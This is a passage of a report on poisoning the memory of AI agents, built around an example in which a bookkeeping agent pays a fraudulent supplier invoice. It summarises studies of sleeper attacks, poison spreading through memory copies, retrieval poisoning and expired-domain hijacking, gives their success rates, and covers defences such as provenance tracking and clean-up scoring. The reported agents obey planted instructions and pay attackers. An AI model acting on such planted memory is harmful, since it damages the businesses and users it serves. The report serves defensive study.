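| 3 February | The thief restores the original page | No change | The bookkeeping agent |
| 20 March | The agent finds the note and pays the invoice | No change | The bookkeeping agent |

The merge on 31 January causes the harm by removing the words "not confirmed" and replacing the page's address with the name of the company's own agent. By March, nobody can tell from the note that it came from a web page, and anyone who found the page would see nothing wrong with it.

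Ordinary summarising loses this information even when no attacker interferes with the merge. *Silence Is Endorsement* (2026) tested what happens to claims marked as unverified. Five summarising programs dropped the mark in 10 to 13 per cent of cases. Models that compressed text for storage in memory dropped it much more often, from 36 per cent of cases for Mistral-7B to 90 per cent for Llama-3.1-8B. These models are small and old, but developers often use cheap models for routine jobs like this.

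Losing the words that express doubt matters because agents rely on a claim's wording. *Manufactured Confidence* (2026) found that agents were more likely to follow a remembered claim when it was phrased confidently, and that naming a source, omitting it or forging an official one made little difference. Adding a warning label afterwards didn't help. Agents ignored a passive label, and when told to distrust their memory, they stopped making decisions. The paper recommends keeping any original doubt when the agent first records a claim, and never basing an important decision on a single memory.

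A programming mistake can also erase the record of a note's origin. *How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (2026) reports that its merging program rebuilt each note's details from a fixed list of fields and silently dropped every other field. An automatic test now checks for this mistake. *From Lossy to Verified* (2026) describes a memory system in which a merged note keeps pointers to the origins of both the old note and the new evidence.

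The problem is harder to fix in a long session, where the agent has to summarise its context window to make room. *Compaction Laundering* (2026) points out that a developer can add a check where a memory program chooses what to store, but a session summary has to cover everything in the window and merges it into one text.

A summary can make a harmless-looking instruction dangerous by leaving out a condition. In an example from *MemSecBench* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026), an attacker adds a payment procedure, valid only until 30 June, to a supplier's PDF. An agent reads the PDF on 30 May and stores the payment details without the end date. On 13 July, it pays an invoice to an account that is no longer in use.

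### Attacks that wait

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Plant, Persist, Trigger*, measured how much more dangerous hostile text becomes when an agent keeps it. In the planting stage of their "sleeper attack", the agent reads the text during an ordinary task and saves it without doing any harm. In the trigger stage, a user's innocent request leads the agent to use what it saved.

The researchers built 474 cases and ran each in four ways, for 1,896 tests per model. In one version, the attack had to work within a single request. In the others, the attack text remained in the session's history, in a memory store or in the agent's "skills", which are procedures it saves for reuse. The table shows average success rates across seven models.

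| What the attacker planted | Immediate attack | Session history | Memory | Skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An instruction | 8.8% | 27.0% | 32.4% | 39.2% |
| An instruction that first needs a detail from the user | 0.5% | 25.7% | 31.5% | 39.0% |
| A false fact | 14.1% | 68.9% | 40.7% | 58.8% |

A model that resists immediate attacks can still be vulnerable to attacks that take effect later. False facts succeeded against GPT-5.4 in 0.7 per cent of immediate attacks, 14.0 per cent of attacks through memory and 63.3 per cent of attacks through a skill. In one case, Qwen3.5-Flash asked for confirmation before deleting a product from an online shop when the attack was immediate. But when the attacker had planted a product number and the user later asked the model to remove a discontinued product, it deleted the product with that number. A check of whether the action matched the request would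 have found nothing wrong, because the user had asked for a deletion.

Attacks that failed at first could also succeed later. When a model had saved the text but done no harm, Li and colleagues made another innocent request in a new session. With false facts in the memory of Qwen3.5-Plus, the second request raised the total success rate among saved attacks from 60.7 to 94.3 per cent. In a longer test, the success rate for false facts in the session's history fell from 62.7 to 40.7 per cent over 20 requests, while the rate for those in skills fell only from 68.5 to 63.1 per cent.

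The best of three defences checked both the tools' outputs and everything the agent proposed to save. It cut the attack's overall success rate for four models from 31.8 to 16.4 per cent. Most of the tests used tools simulated by a language model, which may behave differently from real ones. But in a smaller test with real files, databases and web pages, the attack worked about 40 per cent of the time on both models.

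### Copies of the original

An agent that acts on a poisoned memory may write a new memory about what it did. In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) measured how often poison spreads this way. They gave an agent a series of office tasks, each in a new session, and attached one hostile instruction to one tool result in the first session. The attacker did nothing after that. A language model checked the memories the agent retrieved before each later task for the instruction, whether in its original words, reworded or in part.

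The next table covers 93 series of tasks with GPT-5.6 Luna. The middle columns group the retrievals that contained poison by whether it came from the entries saved in the first session, later copies or both.

| Memory system | Original only | Copies only | Both | Later tasks on which the agent obeyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 60.3% | 8.0% | 31.7% | 21.0% |
| Graphiti | 81.9% | 5.5% | 12.7% | 7.8% |
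| Letta | 77.3% | 1.7% | 21.0% | 15.3% |
| Mem0 | 78.1% | 0.9% | 21.0% | 7.9% |
| Memora | 62.4% | 6.6% | 31.1% | 20.4% |

Copies were present in 18 to 40 per cent of the poisoned retrievals, so a company that deleted only the original entry would often leave copies in the store. That share rose to between 37 and 63 per cent when the researchers used another model to improve the wording of the instruction for each memory system, and the agent then obeyed the instruction on as many as 46.3 per cent of later tasks. On three of the five systems, the improved instruction worked less often in the first session than the original wording had. An agent's good behaviour when it first reads a text is therefore poor evidence that the text will stay harmless.

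A full memory gives some protection. When the store already held about 50 sessions of ordinary conversation and the tasks covered several kinds of work, the agent obeyed the poisoned memory on at most 5.3 per cent of later tasks, because that memory had to compete with others for retrieval. This would probably not protect Harrow Paper's account number, because the agent searches for the supplier by name and few other notes will match.

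### Asking the agent to clean up

Chen and colleagues followed each attack to its consequences and then tested whether the agent could repair its own memory. They ran 310 cases on 24 configurations, which combined two agent programs, four memory systems and three language models. The poison stayed in memory in 84.2 per cent of cases. In 50.3 per cent, it later caused the intended harm, which the researchers confirmed from the affected service's records.

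The largest drop came between recalling a poisoned memory and acting on it. The agent recalled the memory in 76.1 per cent of all cases, but it influenced the task in only 53.7 per cent. Models do reject some bad memories, but once they accepted one, harm nearly always followed.

For the repair test, the researchers restored the poisoned memory and gave every agent the same general request to clean it, without naming the poison. The agents removed or neutralised the poison in 86.3 per cent of cases. They kept all the memories they were supposed to keep in only 62.5 per cent, and did both in 56.1 per cent. They more often removed too much than too little.

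The results depended heavily on the configuration. GPT-5.5 with the A-MEM memory system repaired 93.3 per cent of cases in one agent program, OpenClaw, and 24.0 per cent in the other, Hermes. Each case ran only once per configuration, and a language model judged most of the steps, agreeing with human annotators about 91 per cent of the time. Neither limitation could explain a gap that large. A company should test the whole system on a copy of its store, because a good model doesn't guarantee a good repair.

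Removing poisoned memories works, but finding them is difficult. In *MemPoison* (2026), removing the known poison from the retrieved memories cut poisoned behaviour to below 3 per cent. *MemAudit* (2026) looks for entries that strongly influence harmful behaviour and don't fit with the rest of the store. This works well when there are few poisoned entries, but when there are many, they support each other and start to look like an ordinary group of memories. Removing one then has little effect because the others lead to the same action.

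### Pages that change after approval

An attacker can poison a document collection without adding anything to it if the collection consists of links. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues demonstrated this in 2023 for the image collections used to train AI models, which are often lists of web addresses from which each user later downloads the images. Some of the addresses were on expired domains, and the researchers calculated that an attacker could have bought $60 worth of them and replaced 0.01 per cent of the images in either of two large collections. Lapsed MCP server addresses have the same weakness, except that their buyer answers calls instead of supplying documents.

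They also described an attack on Wikipedia, where volunteers usually correct vandalism quickly. Many AI developers use copies of the site that Wikipedia makes on a regular schedule. Someone who edits a page just before Wikipedia copies it can get a false statement into the copy, even if a volunteer removes the statement from the live page minutes later.

One proposed defence was to publish a hash of each item with its address, so that users could reject anything that had changed. This also rejects legitimate updates, so it works poorly for news or price lists. It would work well for the bookkeeping company's payment policy, which should change only when somebody with authority approves the change.

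Attackers can also add documents to the collection a system searches for answers. In *PoisonedRAG* (2024), Wei Zou and colleagues found that adding five texts written for a particular question made the system give the attacker's answer about 90 per cent of the time, even though the collection held millions of other texts. The size of the collection offers little protection because the search program selects the passages most similar to the question, and the attacker can write text that is very similar. *The Price of Safety* (2026) notes that memory retrieval also ranks entries by similarity, without checking whether they deserve trust.

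Later work has moved towards agents that gather their own material. In 2025, *GraphRAG under Fire* extended the attack to systems that first turn documents into a network of linked facts. Yang and colleagues note that early studies used fixed collections or made strong assumptions about how the attacker inserted text into them, while in newer studies the attacker hides text in ordinary content that the agent reads during a task. A poisoned page can then pass from a document collection into the agent's memory, where the agent can read it many times.

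### One answer from each document

If a model reads ten passages together, a single hostile one can affect how it treats the other nine, for example by describing them as out of date. One defence, which *The Price of Safety* lists among those that act when an agent reads from a store, keeps the passages apart:

1. The search program retrieves a number of passages, say ten.
2. The model answers the question ten times, each time from one passage.
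3. A program combines the answers, for example by choosing the most common one.

A poisoned passage can now change only its own answer. If four of the ten passages are poisoned and the other six all give the right answer, the right answer wins six to four, but if six are poisoned, the attacker wins.

In practice the attacker often needs far fewer than half of the passages, because many passages don't answer the question. Suppose a system retrieves ten passages, four of them poisoned, and only three of the six honest ones contain the answer. The poisoned passages then win the vote four to three. The defence works only while the honest passages that contain the answer outnumber the poisoned ones. *PoisonedRAG* uses five poisoned texts per question, which would fill every place in a system that retrieves five passages and leave no room for honest ones.

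The company's limit for a second signature probably appears in one paragraph of its policy, so two planted paragraphs would be enough to change it. The defence also fails on questions that need facts from two documents, since neither contains the full answer. It works best for facts that many independent authors have written about, unlike a supplier's bank details.

The same idea can protect a company that keeps its memories in several stores. *memorywire*, a common format for different memory systems, queries all the stores and combines their lists by rank. Munirathinam (2026) tested this with two honest stores and one hostile store. Each list gives an entry 1/(60 + *r*) points, where *r* is its rank, starting from zero. An entry at the top of both honest lists gets 2/60, while the hostile store can give an entry at most 1/60. The hostile store never displaced a correct entry, however many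 false ones it returned. When the program instead trusted whichever store reported the highest score, 80 per cent of the results came from the hostile store.

The honest stores in this test always put the right entries at the top. If only one honest store held Harrow Paper's real account number, that entry would get no more points than the false one. If two of the three stores were hostile, the false entry would get more points than the real one.

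### Deleting by origin

After an attack, the company has to remove the poison without destroying the rest of the store. Munirathinam scores a clean-up with three numbers between 0 and 1. *E* is the share of the poison removed, *U* is the share of useful content kept, and *R* measures how well the store resists the poison's return. The score is

2*EU* / (*E* + *U*) × *R*.

The first part is the harmonic mean of *E* and *U*, which stays close to the lower of the two. The score is therefore zero if the clean-up does nothing (*E* = 0) or erases everything (*U* = 0). A clean-up that removes 80 per cent of the poison and keeps 90 per cent of the useful content scores 0.85 if none of the poison returns, but 0.42 if *R* is one half.

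Munirathinam put 30 poisoned entries into a store and compared seven clean-up procedures. The best procedure deleted every entry whose recorded origin was an untrusted source, and scored 0.64. Scanning the entries' content with published security detectors scored 0.036, barely better than doing nothing. The detectors check for leaked passwords and the typical wording of injected instructions, but these entries were plausible false statements, such as "New account ends in 4471".

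*When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026) similarly concluded that a system that scores the trustworthiness of memories by their content gives high trust to a false note that sounds confident. The paper's remedy is to cap the score according to where the note came from, so that confident wording can't raise it above the cap.

Deletion by origin failed completely in one case, where the poison was a sentence inside an otherwise true entry from a trusted source. No procedure could remove that sentence without also destroying the true part. Munirathinam's tool sets such entries aside for a person to read. The test was small, and Munirathinam designed both the benchmark and the format. A more serious limitation is that the procedure only works if the untrusted sources are known in advance.

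### Tracing descendants

Deletion by origin also requires the origin to survive every summary. Ouyang and Hou (2026), in *MemLineage*, designed a memory system that keeps track of it:

1. Whoever writes an entry signs it, and the system adds it to a log that nobody can alter unnoticed.
2. When an agent writes a new entry, the system records which earlier entries the agent had in front of it. It gives each of these "parents" a weight from 0 to 1 for how much it influenced the new text.
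3. The new entry inherits the worst trust level among the parents whose weight is above a threshold.
4. Before a sensitive action, such as a payment, a program checks the entries that justify it and refuses if any of them descends from an untrusted source.

The agent can still read untrusted entries and use them for harmless work. In the Harrow Paper example, the merged note of 31 January would inherit the label of the altered web page, and the program would block the payment in March.

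A poisoned memory can get past a system that checks only signatures. In a test by Ouyang and Hou, an agent summarised an outside company's document in one session and acted on the summary in another. The signature-only system recorded the summary as trusted, with no parent entries, because an authorised writer had signed it, and the attack worked. *MemLineage* recorded that the summary had one untrusted parent and blocked the action. This test was scripted, so it shows only that the rule works as intended. With a real model, GPT-5.3 Codex, the attack succeeded in 5 of 20 trials without a defence and in none with *MemLineage*.

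The weights are the weak point. Suppose a hostile text influences the first summary with a weight of 0.9, and each further summary reduces the weight by 30 per cent. The weights are then 0.90, 0.63, 0.44, 0.31 and 0.22. With a threshold of 0.3, the system loses track of the hostile text at the fifth summary and treats that summary as trusted. Ouyang and Hou recommend a threshold of at most 0.1 for chains of that length. The simplest setting counts everything the agent had read as a full parent, so it never loses track of a recorded parent. But an agent that often reads the web would soon have very few memories it could use for a payment.

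Records of which entries derive from which also help to repair a store after it has been poisoned. In Uyar's *Selective Revocation and Replay*, an operator names the bad entry, and the system withdraws everything derived from it. The system then repeats the affected writing steps without the bad material, so a summary of nine true notes and one false note becomes a summary of the nine. In scripted tests, deleting the bad entry or all of its descendants stopped the attack but also lost all the useful facts the tests asked about. Repeating the writing steps kept 75 per cent of those facts. Restoring an earlier copy of the whole store and redoing everything since then kept the same share, but took 17 extra model calls, compared with nine for repeating only the affected steps.

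The advantage disappeared when the agent kept one running summary instead of separate notes, because each version depended on the last and the system had to redo everything. Uyar's method also can't undo a payment, and it assumes that the operator already knows which entry is bad. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey, advises that any report of a repair should state which descendants of the bad entry were checked and which were out of reach. In a store shared between organisations, many may be out of reach. According to *Always-On Agents* (2026), another survey, a deletion there has to reach every copy that any agent derived from the entry, and few systems guarantee this.

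### When the early entries were true

All of these methods have trouble with the accounting server, because it supplied two years of true records before the false ones. Its entries all have the same origin and equally valid signatures. *MemLineage* would have passed the false account number along with the rest, since the company had labelled the server as trusted. Ouyang and Hou also exclude attackers who have stolen a signing key. Once the company learns that the server has turned hostile, it can use the records of descent to find everything based on the server's replies, but most of that is true.

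Recording how much the company trusted a source at the time makes false entries harder to remove. *SuperLocalMemory* (Bhardwaj, 2026) describes a store that saves the writer's current trust score with every entry and blocks writers whose score falls below 0.3. In one test, an agent wrote honestly 100 times and then turned hostile for 100 operations, and its score fell from 0.902 to 0.249. If each hostile entry counted equally, the score would have crossed the limit only after about 77 of them. The first false entry would carry a score of about 0.9, so a clean-up that deleted low-scoring entries would keep it.

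Such features can also fail unnoticed. *SuperLocalMemory* was supposed to forget entries from less trusted writers faster. *SuperLocalMemory 4.0* (2026) reports that the feature had never had any effect, because the program looked for the writers' names in the wrong table, didn't find them and gave every writer full trust.

One option is to delete only what the server supplied after it turned hostile. In an invented example, the store holds 2,000 true records, half of them from the accounting server, which also supplied 20 false records spread evenly through its last 40. The table applies Munirathinam's score and assumes that no poison returns.

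| What the company deletes | False records removed | True records kept | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 100% | 0 |
| Everything from the server | 100% | 50% | 0.67 |
| The server's last 40 records | 100% | 99% | 0.99 |
| Its last 240 records (200 too many) | 100% | 89% | 0.94 |
| Its last 20 records (20 too few) | 50% | 99.5% | 0.67 |

When in doubt, the company should choose the earlier date, because a date that is much too early does little harm, while one that is slightly too late leaves half the false records in place. The late date scores better than it should. Its score equals that of deleting everything, even though ten false account numbers would remain and each could cost the company 8,000 dollars.

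Finding the date of the change is difficult because a hostile source still gives mostly true answers. If every record after the change were false, the company could check one in the middle, discard half the period and repeat, finding the date among 1,020 records in about ten checks. But if only half are false, a single check after the change has an even chance of finding a true record and sending the search the wrong way. Checking five neighbouring records at each step reduces that chance to about 3 per cent. If the source lied only once in 50 records, five checks would find no false records 90 per cent of the time, and the company would have to check nearly everything. Rare lies are also hard to detect with the change-detection score described earlier.

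Evidence from outside the store is often better for dating when a source turned hostile. A domain's registration record shows when a stranger bought the source's web address, and a tool's version history shows when an update changed its code. After a break-in, the provider's logs may show when the intruder first got in, which can be well before anyone noticed. Mittwald, for example, noticed its intruder two weeks after the attacker had first tested the flaw. A customer cleaning up after a similar attack should start from the date of that first test. A patient attacker who owned the source from the beginning leaves no such trace, so the first false record is the only marker.

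The company can avoid much of this problem by blocking agents from using any of the server's records for payments, whatever their date, while leaving them available for less risky work. If 60 of the records contain bank details, confirming each with a 4-dollar telephone call would cost 240 dollars, far less than a stolen payment. Agents could then use the confirmed records for payments again, with the call recorded as their new origin.

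Blocking a record must stop agents from retrieving it. Many memory systems keep outdated facts for their history and only mark them as invalid. In *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026) tested five systems with a withdrawn policy and its replacement, and none enforced the withdrawal in every case. Two returned both versions and ranked the withdrawn one first, and agents then took the unsafe action in more than 40% of trials. The text agents received didn't include the invalid mark. The company should therefore ask an agent for Harrow Paper's account number and see whether 4471 comes back before it lets any agent pay the supplier again.
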